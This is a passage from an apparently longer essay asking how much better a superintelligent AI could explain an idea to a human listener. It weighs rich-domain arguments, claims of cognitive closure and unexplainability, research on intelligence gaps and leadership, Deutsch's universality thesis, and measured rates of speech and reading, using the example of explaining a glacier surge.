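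So positional numerals may have saved learners less than the counts suggest, and learners had to learn a table first to get part of that saving. A new way of presenting the glacier could also require some learning first. If the 20-step account works only after the treasurer has taken 30 steps to learn a new way to think about flow, she has 50 steps to learn instead of 60, and the flawless speaker saves only 20 minutes. The new framework would be much more worthwhile if she later used it for avalanches and landslides too.

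Good reorganisations can also take a long time to spread. The decimal place-value system replaced Roman numerals between 1200 and 1500, according to *Learning and understanding numeral systems*. In a CaMP Anthropology interview, the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis attributes the decline of Roman numerals to economic, social and communicative factors, such as the printing press and rising literacy. He rejects explanations based on how useful each system looks in hindsight. Quanta Magazine's *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought* (2026) presents the historian David Dunning's related view that mathematical notation is a social technology.

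If the system taught the treasurer an excellent notation that nobody else used, she would have to translate everything into the usual notation before discussing it with the town council. That is a reason to avoid new notation in a one-hour lesson. The system could still put the steps in a better order or find a simpler derivation, since neither requires anyone else to change how they write.

The slow spread of new notation is weak evidence of how well a speaker could explain something to one listener. The time people took to find good ways to reorganise a subject is more relevant. If a much better way to teach a subject can go unnoticed for centuries, then even the best teachers of those centuries fell far short of the best possible explanation. A mind that could find such improvements in minutes would have an enormous advantage. But the famous cases are the successes, so we can't tell from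 them how many subjects have a much shorter version still undiscovered, and the glacier may not be one of them.

### Whether a human mind is a rich domain

The general argument that there is much room for improvement is that dealing with a human mind is much more like the games in which machines have overtaken people than like tic-tac-toe. *Rich domain*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, gives two conditions for a domain to be rich relative to our intelligence. First, there must be too many possible strategies, arranged too irregularly, for us to search for all the best ones. Second, we must not be able to prove easily, from what we know about how the domain works, that some outcome is impossible. The entry places the human brain on a spectrum that runs from purely abstract tic-tac-toe, through abstract chess and Go, to the real world.

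Explaining the glacier seems to meet the first condition. If the account has 20 steps and each can be put in five reasonable ways, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible lessons, even with the steps in a fixed order. No populariser can compare more than a tiny fraction of them. It also seems to meet the second condition, since nobody can prove how much the treasurer could learn from the best possible hour of explanation.

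Neither condition shows that the best lesson is much better than a good one. Most of the 95 trillion may be about equally effective. A rich domain can also contain a bottleneck, and the treasurer's intake rate would still limit any lesson the system chose. Being unable to prove that there is a low ceiling is also not evidence against one.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a reason to take the argument seriously anyway. An agent that knows things we don't can succeed with strategies we wouldn't have recognised as good, just as people in the 11th century wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. The best explanation of the glacier might similarly look odd to the populariser until he saw it work. But Arbital also notes that an AI can surprise us while being less competent than we are, because it searches among options we find hard to handle,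 so an odd explanation could just be a bad one.

The same entry shows how a narrow game can become rich. A tic-tac-toe player who can do no better than tie on the board might still win by acting outside the game, say by offering a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. Persuasion has many such moves, including flattery and bribery, but none would help the treasurer forecast the next surge. A human mind is probably a richer domain for someone who wants agreement than for someone who wants to be understood, so an argument that superhuman persuasion is possible doesn't automatically apply to explanation.

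A more modest argument assumes only abilities that humans already have. Some people who expect superhuman persuasion point out that the most effective salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each succeed with only some people, but that most people would fall for at least one of them. A speaker who combined all their abilities would therefore be more persuasive than any of them. This would only be a minimum, because the best human may be well below what is possible, as in chess, where Second Thoughts notes that the free program Stockfish would easily beat Magnus Carlsen.

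Applied to explanation, the argument depends on whether different popularisers fail with different listeners. Suppose ten popularisers can each get 30% of listeners to understand the glacier. If their successes are independent, only about 3% of listeners (0.7¹⁰) would understand none of the ten explanations. A speaker who could adopt any of the ten styles, and knew which one suited each listener, would succeed with the other 97%. But if all ten succeed with the same 30%, perhaps those who remember the most physics from school, this speaker would do no better than any one of them. Researchers could find out which case is closer to the truth by giving the same listeners several explanations of one idea and seeing whether the same people fail each time.

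Different explainers probably succeed with the same people more often than different persuaders do. A voter who distrusts one politician's manner may warm to another's, even if both make the same promises. But a listener who has never learned what pressure is will have trouble understanding the glacier, whoever explains it. Combining the strengths of human explainers would most help people who understand pressure but have only heard explanations that didn't suit them.

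## Whether some ideas are beyond any human listener

People who argue about how much a better speaker could help usually assume that the treasurer could eventually understand the glacier. Other writers think that neither she nor any other human could understand some of a superintelligence's ideas, however well the system explained them. The system could not be compared with the populariser on such an idea, because he could not understand it either.

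### Cats and calculus

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Schwartz (2022) argues that people have no more reason to expect machines to explain everything to them than to expect to teach calculus to a cat. He estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and a cat's has about 10 trillion. By that estimate, a species that can learn calculus has only ten times as many synapses as one that can't. He compared synapses with the adjustable numbers in a language model, and in 2022 he expected the models to overtake humans by the end of the decade.

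But counting connections is a crude way to measure what a mind can understand. The cat, like Barak and Edelman's dog, is also a poor stand-in for the treasurer, because it shares no language with its teacher. If language and abstract thought are a single large step that humans have taken and cats haven't, a cat's failure to learn from us is little evidence of whether we could learn from something cleverer.

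Schwartz's better evidence comes from particle physics. Physicists identify top quarks from the debris they leave when they decay. Traditionally, they look for features predicted by theory, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated debris identify top quarks significantly better. Physicists can extract a few understandable measurements from such a network, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those measurements alone, and he expects the gap to grow. He suggests that machines may come to use concepts even more powerful than symmetry, one of the central ideas of modern physics, and that humans may never understand them.

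The network's extra accuracy might come from a concept like that, or it might come from adding up thousands of weak clues with no underlying concept. In the second case, a physicist who failed to understand the network would not be missing any insight. The system could give her only a list of the clues and their weights.

Mario Krenn and colleagues argue, contrary to Schwartz, that a machine that understands something should be able to pass the knowledge on to a human. Schwartz likens this to the saying, often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a Nobel laureate and a child have the same cognitive capacity on the timescale of evolution. So even if every good physicist could explain her work to a child, it wouldn't follow that a far more advanced mind could explain its work to a physicist.

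The philosopher Colin McGinn calls the kind of barrier Schwartz has in mind "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. McGinn thinks humans are closed in this way to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Such an idea might still be short and simple, and easy for a different kind of mind.

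### What the impossibility results show

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Yampolskiy tries to prove two limits on how well people can understand the decisions of advanced AI systems. The first is that, for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

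He illustrates the first claim with a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages based on 100 facts about the applicant. A list of all 100 facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. Mentioning only the two most important facts makes the explanation easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

Yampolskiy generalizes the point by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter version. The same holds at any length, and he concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the complete system that made them.

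The counting argument correctly shows that some strings can't be shortened, but not that interesting ideas are among them. A useful theory of glaciers has to be shorter than a record of everything every glacier has done, so the ideas most worth explaining are ones that compress well. However, a short explanation can still be hard to understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

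Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy is also much higher than the treasurer needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who write about explaining the inner workings of neural networks, say that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for. An account that ignores most of the details could be good enough for the treasurer to decide whether to move the road. The mortgage applicant might need more detail, because she may want to know exactly what change would have got her the loan.

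Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so there could be minds with far more, which no human could fully understand. This is true if full understanding means having a separate mental state for each state of the other mind. But the glacier also has vastly more possible states than the treasurer's brain, and she can ignore almost all of them and still learn why it surges.

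Two of the theorems he borrows are narrower than the barrier he argues for:

- Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem implies that no agent, human or artificial, can satisfy a certain strict, deductive standard of comprehending itself. Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. But the glacier is not part of the system, and a limit on self-knowledge doesn't prevent a mind from explaining something else.
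- Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define a number, *k*, for how hard a string is to comprehend, as distinct from how long it is or how slow it is to compute. No general procedure can calculate *k* for every string, although one can check whether a string is comprehensible at any given *k*. This gives a way to say that one idea is harder than another. To get a barrier from it, someone would have to show that humans have a maximum *k* and that an important idea exceeds it.

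Yampolskiy's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't identify any idea that the system understands and the treasurer can't. He treats a decision as a mathematical conjecture and its explanation as a proof, and notes that some true conjectures have no proof. But if a statement can't be proved from a given set of axioms, a superintelligence can't prove it from them either. He also cautions that translating decisions into conjectures may not preserve their meaning.

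Yampolskiy makes a more relevant comparison with simple and complex machines. A machine with a small fixed memory can't check whether the brackets match in every possible formula, because they may be nested more deeply than it can track, but a machine with expandable memory can. He thinks humans would be similarly limited in practice compared with a superintelligence, though he allows that with infinite time they would belong to the same class of machine. The treasurer can match brackets nested far more deeply than she could track in her head if she writes them down. So this argument points to a limit that depends on time and equipment, which is weaker than cognitive closure.

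Yampolskiy predicts that people could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high, and adds that the practical barrier may be much lower. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and far too few people have ever lived to calibrate a test at that level. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a concept required an IQ of 250, other than by seeing that everyone failed to understand it.

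### Wide gaps in intelligence between people

If communication already fails between people who differ a lot in intelligence, it might fail much more badly between people and a superintelligence. Yampolskiy writes that people explaining something across a wide "communication range", for example to a small child, can only oversimplify or tell a convenient lie. He cites the psychologist Leta Hollingworth, whom people often credit with the rule that communication breaks down when two people differ by more than about 30 IQ points.

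Hollingworth's rule, as people usually quote it, says that schoolchildren won't keep following a leader who is more than about 30 IQ points above them. According to the Davidson Institute's *Extreme Precocity*, she had concluded by 1926 that leaders tend to be more intelligent than their group, but not too much more. She thought that a child with an IQ above 160 had little chance of becoming a popular leader in an ordinary school. The rule is about leadership, and a child can understand a classmate without wanting to follow him.

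In *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, Hollingworth (1942) reports that in 23 years of searching in and around New York she found only 12 children who tested at 180 or above. One six-year-old with an IQ of 187 wanted to organise complicated games that led to some distant goal, while the other six-year-olds were happy to throw a ball around. They didn't know many of the words he used all the time, and she writes that they literally could not understand each other.

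A child's IQ was then his mental age divided by his actual age, times 100, so the boy's mental age was over 12. His playmates were therefore much like any six-year-olds listening to a 12-year-old, and most of them would have learned his vocabulary within a few years. The older children of his own mental age presumably understood him better, but they turned him away too, because he was too little. Of the six such children Hollingworth discusses in this passage, only one had no conspicuous trouble in play, and that child went to a private school where a number of pupils tested above 140.

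The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned ideas like these into a mathematical theory in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) explain its four models in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* In the first, a person's influence depends only on the share of people he surpasses in intelligence. That share rises from 50% at an IQ of 100 to 84% at 116 and 98% at 132 (with a standard deviation of 16), so each extra step in intelligence adds less influence but never reduces it. The second model adds that people can't understand anyone more than about 16 points above them. Influence then peaks at an IQ of 108, where the largest share of people are below the leader but still close enough to understand him.

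The third model also subtracts the share of people who are more intelligent than the leader and might challenge him. Let *z* be the leader's distance above the group's average and *w* the widest gap that people can understand across, both in standard deviations, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group below *z*. His influence is then

[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − *w*)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)],

which is highest at *z* = *w*/2 + (ln 2)/*w*. With a *w* of 1 the peak comes at about 1.2, or an IQ of 119. The fourth model moves this peak up or down with the average intelligence of the group.

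Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. They collected ratings of 379 leaders from 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses. For 171 of the leaders, they also had intelligence scores from a 12-minute test. They assumed that the people being led had an average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that ratings of good leadership would peak at a leader's IQ of about 124. The ratings rose and then fell with intelligence, peaking at an IQ of about 120, which was not significantly different from the prediction.

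But the position of the peak is very weak evidence of how wide a gap people can communicate across. Raising *w* from 1 to 2 means that people can understand someone 30 points above them on the study's scale instead of 15, but it moves the predicted peak only from 124 to about 126. The study couldn't distinguish 120 from 124, so it couldn't have detected that shift. The sample also had few very intelligent leaders. The 171 leaders' scores averaged about 111 with a standard deviation of about 12, so if the scores followed a bell curve, only about four leaders would have scored above 135.

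Another reason the study has little bearing on explanation is that the raters judged how people led, and nobody tested whether the raters understood what their leaders had told them. A rater may mark down a very clever manager for seeming aloof, even if his instructions are clear. Antonakis and colleagues mention research in which brighter American presidents performed better in office overall but won election by narrower margins.

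Simonton's theory also assumes that intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say, because simplifying might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders did simplify, and everyone accepted the result, comprehension would stop mattering and the first model would apply, in which more intelligence never reduces influence. The theory therefore leaves out the skill a better explainer would use. A machine free to adapt its vocabulary to the treasurer could be far more intelligent than she is without talking over her head.

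### The case that nothing is out of reach

Deutsch bases his claim that people are universal explainers on a comparison with computers. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks human minds are similarly universal in what they can explain. A superintelligence might think much faster than we do and hold far more in mind at once, but in his view people could still, in principle, understand any thought it had. If its advantage is only speed and memory, he argues, people can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

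People can keep only a handful of new items in mind at once, so some ideas are too big to hold in mind whole. But people have found ways around this limit for centuries. Most adults could multiply two 50-digit numbers on paper in an afternoon, though nobody can do it in their head without training. Someone who accepts Deutsch's view would expect a superintelligence to be more efficient than humanity but not more powerful, just as a mathematician can solve in a day what would take a student a year.

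Critics answer that only an imaginary computer with unlimited memory is universal. Every real computer is finite, so some programs will always be too big for it. The treasurer has one lifetime and can't replace her brain. If that limits which theories she can entertain, a shortage of memory or time has much the same effect as a barrier in principle.

Another doubt is about where universality begins. Some people can learn quantum physics and others apparently can't, however hard they try. If universality is all or nothing, it should start somewhere between them, and it would be odd if that point fell just below the cleverest people alive. If it comes in degrees, something could have more of it than we do. Defenders of universality reply that people who fail at physics mostly lack time, interest or good teaching, or have a particular impairment. They argue that such an impairment doesn't show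 that humans in general lack universality, just as a broken laptop doesn't show that laptops aren't universal computers.

Some defenders also argue that language can always add new words for new thoughts. But people wouldn't notice that their language lacked a word for a thought they couldn't have. Similarly, a notation that can express every whole number, however large, seems complete to someone who has never heard of fractions.

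Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hopeful view in a form that researchers might one day test. People could learn some of the concepts that a machine understands and humans don't, given effort or a good translation. The rest, which they call alien concepts, have no effective translation into human terms. Their strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the machine's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions assume people have enough time, concise explanations and tools that aid memory, so even the strong version doesn't imply that the treasurer could understand the machine's ideas in an hour.

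They restrict both versions to intelligences in some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave to future work to define. The principle might therefore cover only minds fairly similar to ours. They call it a conjecture and offer no arguments that it is true. They do argue that research into the inner workings of neural networks depends on at least the weak version, but that dependence wouldn't show that the weak version is true.

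### Following every step without understanding the whole

Even if the treasurer could carry out any computation with enough paper, she might not understand it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. With good enough rules, his answers might be perfect. The treasurer could similarly spend years computing, step by step, what the system's theory predicts for a glacier, and still have no idea why the glacier surges.

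This is a serious objection to Deutsch's comparison. A six-year-old can learn the rules for combining "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", and could then, in principle, work through the logic of a computer chip with a pencil. But she would fail a transfer test, because she wouldn't know what the chip was for, couldn't adapt the design to a new purpose, and couldn't work out a rule again if she forgot it.

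A defender of universality can answer that once the treasurer has followed ten steps, she can often replace them with a single idea, such as "the water can't escape, so the pressure builds up". Schwartz describes physicists as working this way, mastering manageable blocks before they generalise. If a 1,000-step account breaks up neatly into tens, the treasurer can learn 100 small ideas, then ten larger ones that each summarise ten of those, and finally one that summarises the ten. She never has to think about more than ten things at once, and she ends with a picture of the whole.

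This fails for an idea that can't be broken into parts. Suppose an outcome depends on 1,000 factors, and the effect of each one depends on all the others. There are 499,500 pairs of factors, before counting larger combinations, and no one can summarise any group of ten without knowing the values of the other 990. The treasurer could look up any single pair, but she would never have a manageable picture of the whole. If a superintelligence could hold the whole in mind and reason with it flexibly, it would understand something that she could not.

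It is also possible that nobody could understand such a thing. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left by checking every possible continuation. Some of the wins take 50 moves or more, and strong players often can't see the point of individual moves. Perhaps a good teacher could find patterns in them that people would recognise. But the only reason for a move may be that the alternatives are worse, as with the queen sacrifice that Barak and Edelman describe. In that case, even a superintelligence would have no deeper explanation to give. Deutsch claims only that people can understand whatever can be explained, so a fact without an explanation wouldn't contradict him.

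Even when an idea breaks up well into steps, a long chain of them is easy to get wrong. Suppose the treasurer has to follow all 1,000 steps, with a 0.99 probability of getting each one right, and mistakes are independent. Her chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Another listener who gets each step right with probability 0.9999 succeeds about 90% of the time. Anyone who watched them both would probably conclude that the idea was beyond the treasurer, even though the two listeners would seem almost equally good on any single step.

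She can close most of this gap by checking her work. If she checks every step and corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, her error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, which gives her about the same 90% chance as the other listener. But mistakes are not always independent. Someone who misunderstands pressure may repeat the same error when she checks, so she might need another person or a different method to catch it. Checking could also easily double the time she needs, which is about 33 hours for one pass through 1,000 steps at 30 steps an hour.

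Extra time can't help the treasurer if the idea has no parts small enough for her to follow. If it does, what looks like a hard limit may be a soft one, meaning that more learning is possible but eventually stops being worth the effort. Skycak argues in *Q&A* that most people's limits in learning are of this kind. People can usually build up a skill gradually from simpler ones, but they have limited lifespans and other things to do. He thinks this is why nobody can give a clean example of a topic that is above most people's ceiling and doesn't depend on background they lack. The treasurer has only an hour, so even a soft limit may be enough to stop her.

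### An air conditioner in the tenth century

People who lack background knowledge can easily seem to lack ability. Suppose, to use Arbital's example, that someone shows a man in the tenth century an exact drawing of an air conditioner. He understands the problem of cooling a house, and might suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but he can't make sense of the drawing.

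He could learn, though. He knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind, so he can grasp that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates. He could find out with a pump that air gets hotter when it is squeezed. The speaker can then describe a liquid that evaporates in pipes inside the house and takes up heat there. A pump squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors, so it loses heat outside and turns back into a liquid. The liquid then passes into a section of pipe at lower pressure, where it cools and can start again. He doesn't need to learn about electricity yet, because he can imagine a waterwheel driving the pump.

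His conceptual gap (the concepts he lacked that the idea depends on) was wide, but each new concept rested on something he already understood. We have no reason to think his brain was less able than ours. Before the first lesson, though, he could not have known that an explanation existed. The treasurer would be in the same position with a superintelligence's stranger ideas. If the drawing made no sense to her, she couldn't tell whether a week of lessons would be enough or whether understanding it required a different kind of brain.

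A chimpanzee could enjoy the cool air from the same machine and perhaps learn to switch it on, but nobody knows of any lessons that would teach it why the machine works. If it only lacks memory, time and a patient enough teacher, as some people think, then even the best example of a barrier between species is a soft limit. If no amount of teaching would help, as others think, then a real barrier separates chimpanzees from humans, but that doesn't tell us whether another separates humans from more capable minds.

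Partial progress is one sign that a listener lacks only background. After a day of lessons, the tenth-century man could probably answer a new question, such as whether the pipe outside the house should feel hot or cold. If he got more of these questions right as the lessons went on, his teacher would have reason to continue. A barrier would become much more plausible if intelligent people with good teachers could recite every step after years of study but did no better on new questions.

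### What each side would count as a counterexample

A convincing counterexample to Deutsch would have to be an idea that a machine clearly understood and people failed to learn. The machine would have to use the idea on many new problems and teach it to other machines, because otherwise a defender of Deutsch could say that it had only a list of facts and no explanation. The people would have to be able and motivated, and still fail after years of time with computers and the best explanations the machine could produce. Otherwise the defender could say that they needed better lessons.

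He could also say that they needed more time, however long they had tried. To make his claim testable, he would have to name a limit in advance, such as ten years of full-time study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi face a similar difficulty with the weak version of their principle, because someone first has to decide how to measure "most" of a machine's important behaviour. They accept that a convincing disproof should lead researchers in their field to consider changing direction.

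People who believe in a barrier claim only that some ideas are beyond us, so no number of successful explanations could refute them completely, but evidence could undermine their particular examples. If physicists extracted a set of understandable measurements that identified top quarks as well as the neural network does, Schwartz's example would no longer support his case. A theory of consciousness that people understood and that held up under testing would count against McGinn.

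Yampolskiy's general claim is harder to test. He accepts that people can understand simple systems in restricted fields, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A short, exact and understandable rule that reproduced every decision of a superhuman system would be a counterexample for that system, but he could still expect other systems to be incomprehensible. To test his IQ barrier, someone would need to measure how hard a concept is before seeing who fails to learn it. Otherwise, he could say that any concept people did learn had needed an IQ below 250.

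Researchers can test smaller versions of these claims now, for example by trying to teach grandmasters chess concepts taken from a machine. Success would show that one concept that had seemed alien can be taught, at least to experts. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the lessons might have been bad or too short.

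## How fast a listener can take in an idea

The argument for a low ceiling assumes that the treasurer can absorb only a limited amount in an hour, whoever is talking. Nobody has measured how many ideas a person can absorb in that time, but researchers have measured how fast people speak, read and react, and how much they can hold in mind at once, which limits how much of a message she can take in.

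### Speech, reading and reaction

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin explains that two bits can distinguish four possibilities and ten bits 1,024. A syllable therefore carries more bits when it is harder to guess.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud at their normal speed. They measured speed in syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. From large collections of written text, they calculated how hard each syllable is to guess given the syllable before it in the same word. This ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. People spoke more slowly in languages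 with more informative syllables, so the languages differed less in information per second than in syllables per second. The average was about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

This is a rate of speaking, so it is only indirect evidence of how fast listeners can take in ideas. Coupé and colleagues suggest that one reason no language is both dense and fast is that listeners couldn't keep up. Commenters on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) object that the sample leaves out several of the largest language families, which weakens the claim that the rate is universal. But sign languages seem to convey meaning about as fast as spoken ones, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, so the limit probably doesn't come only from speech or hearing.

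The figure of 39 bits per second is also too high, because it assumes that a listener uses only one earlier syllable as context, and real listeners use more. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries about one bit per letter. Speech at 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for narrating a lesson, would then carry about 13 bits per second, assuming five letters per word. This figure is lower than 39 partly because it accounts for more context and partly because the speech is slower.

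No single figure is right for everyone, because people differ in what they can guess. *How the Probabilistic Structure of Grammatical Context Shapes Speech* notes that the samples of language people hear diverge as their experience grows. A glaciologist may expect a technical term that the treasurer does not.

Reading is faster than listening to a lesson. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. The participants were mostly university students, and the general public may be slower. In one of the studies, students averaged 248 words per minute and other adults 218. People also read more slowly when they have to learn something. Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, put the pace at 200 words per minute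 for someone preparing for a multiple-choice test and 138 for someone who has to recall the text from memory.

Listeners can follow faster speech than they normally hear, but how much faster depends on the material. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which people still understood speech well at up to 275 words per minute. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which listeners could still answer questions about series of numbers and letters when the recording played at nearly twice its normal speed. But comprehension of a formal lecture, which is more like an explanation of a glacier, fell with any increase in speed.

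Zheng and Meister also claim, much more broadly, that people process only about 10 bits per second whatever they are doing. For example, an advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or ten letters per second at one bit each. A record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

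The rates in Zheng and Meister's table vary more than their headline figure of 10 bits per second suggests. It lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects within half a second. At Brysbaert's average reading speed and one bit per letter, reading comes to about 20. Zheng and Meister can ignore these differences because they are comparing behaviour with the senses, which collect about a billion bits per second. But for the treasurer, taking in 40 bits per second instead of 10 would be like having four hours instead of one.

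*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. A typist could copy a physics textbook at the full 10 bits per second without understanding any of it.

### The budget for one hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at 39 bits per second the system could speak about 140,000 bits to the treasurer, or 17.5 kilobytes. A photograph taken on a phone is often more than a hundred times as large. The other measurements give these budgets:

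| Measurement | Rate | In one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, with one earlier syllable as context (Coupé and colleagues) | 39 bits per second | 140,000 bits (17.5 kilobytes) |
| Lesson at 160 words per minute, with full context (Zheng and Meister) | 13 bits per second | 48,000 bits (6 kilobytes), or 9,600 words |
| Human behaviour in general (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits per second | 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes) |
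| Silent reading of non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 words per minute | 14,300 words |
| Reading to learn (Carver) | 200 words per minute | 12,000 words |
| Reading to memorise (Carver) | 138 words per minute | 8,300 words |

A speaker who gave the treasurer a text instead of talking could get about 50% more words into the hour. The populariser can do this as easily as the system can, but he can't type as fast as she reads. In the policy conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters wrote at only about a seventh of an average adult's reading speed.

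These budgets limit how much information a message can carry, but they don't measure how much the listener understands. Random letters carry 4.7 bits each, far more than letters in English prose, but someone who read them for an hour would learn nothing worth knowing. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's correct and incorrect videos about force were about equally long. Two speakers could use the same number of bits in an hour, even if one left the treasurer able to solve ten new problems and the other only two.

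### Why an expert needs a sentence and a novice needs a course

How long a message must be to convey an idea depends on what the listener already knows. The conditional description length of an idea is the length of the shortest message that would let a particular listener reconstruct the idea from her existing knowledge. We can write this as *L*(idea | *K*), where *K* is what she knows.

Suppose the system explains the glacier in one sentence: "The bed's drainage switches from channels to linked cavities." A glaciologist could read those nine words in about two seconds. He already knows that meltwater runs off easily through wide channels and slowly through small cavities, that trapped water builds up pressure, and that high water pressure supports part of the ice's weight, which reduces friction. He can therefore work out why the glacier would start to slide.

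The treasurer knows none of this. The system would first have to tell her that water flows under glaciers, then how it melts channels in the ice and why the weight of the ice squeezes them shut. It would also have to explain what pressure is, and how water can hold up something as heavy as a glacier. She might need examples and a few exercises before she could use each idea, and some of the ideas depend on others.

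If the glaciologist already had 1,024 equally plausible explanations in mind, the system could pick out the right one with ten bits of information. The treasurer would learn nothing from those ten bits, because she has no such list to choose from.

More generally, if *G* is her conceptual gap, then, apart from a small allowance for joining the two parts of the message,

*L*(idea | *K*) ≤ *L*(*G* | *K*) + *L*(idea | *K* and *G*).

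The first term on the right is for teaching the missing concepts, and the second is for stating the idea to someone who has them. The first term is zero for the glaciologist and nearly the whole total for the treasurer. But the formula gives only an upper limit, because the treasurer may not need every concept the expert uses. A speaker who compared the bed to a blocked drain might not have to mention linked cavities.

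### What a perfect speaker can save

As in the toy model, a perfect speaker can cut only waste, including anything a real speaker adds because he isn't sure what the treasurer knows. If the shortest message that conveys the idea is *L* bits long and she can receive at most *C* bits per second, even a perfect speaker needs at least *L*/*C* seconds, unless he changes the idea or the listener.

Greater intelligence can't get round this, because a message of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ ideas.

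This limit is much less restrictive than it looks. A person can read about 14,300 words in an hour, and the central point of many scientific theories fits into a few hundred. Euclid's postulates fit on one page, and thousands of theorems follow from them. A speaker could read the postulates to the treasurer in two minutes and tell her to work out the rest, but that might take her years.

The useful quantity is the shortest message from which a listener can reconstruct the idea in the time she has to listen and think. The less time she has to think, the longer that message usually has to be, because the speaker must spell out steps she could otherwise work out herself. If she has too little time, no message will be enough. The perfect speaker would often choose a longer explanation than the shortest possible one, perhaps 40 minutes of talk with pauses for thought.

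He can therefore skip what the treasurer already knows, keep her from following dead ends, and choose the line of thought that leaves her the least work. He can't do the remaining work for her, and nobody can calculate how much there is. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the length of the shortest description of every string, so even a superintelligence might not know how much further it could improve an explanation.

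### How practice loosens the limit

Working memory, the few items people can keep in mind while they think, limits how an explanation can be ordered and grouped, as well as its length. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven "chunks" over a short time. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide variety of data and argued that the real limit is only three to five. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001) defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with other chunks.

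Not everyone agrees on the number or its cause. Rensink (2001), in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, reports that in experiments on noticing changes in a scene, the limit is four items when people detect that something has changed and one when they detect that nothing has. He adds that these may not be limits of a central memory. Cowan notes that some psychologists doubt that a separate short-term store exists. But an explanation with 20 new parts has to reach the treasurer in pieces, whether she can hold one, four or seven parts at a time.

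With practice, a listener can fit more into each chunk. Suppose she hears the binary digits 110 101 001 111, which are 12 separate items and too many to hold in memory. If she has learned to recognise 110 as 6, 101 as 5, 001 as 1 and 111 as 7, she only has to remember four numbers. There are eight such codes for groups of three digits, and each extra digit per group doubles the number of codes, so groups of ten would require 1,024. If each code takes a minute to learn (an invented figure), the eight take eight minutes and the 1,024 take about 17 hours.

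That is why the memory limit can loosen a great deal over months of practice but hardly at all within an hour. Examples of skilled performance support this. Zheng and Meister point out that expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, because they can no longer use the familiar patterns of English. Champions at memorising cards typically imagine walking through a place they know and put each item somewhere along the route. People speaking a second language transmit much less information per second than native speakers, according to *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech*.

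For the treasurer, meltwater, channels, pressure, weight and friction are five separate items, even before the speaker explains how they affect one another. After a few months of study, she might think of them together as "blocked drainage" and have room left for something else. In a single hour, the speaker does better to use a chunk she already has, as the comparison with an unnoticed debt does. Even if he knows many analogies, he can use only those that draw on what she already knows.

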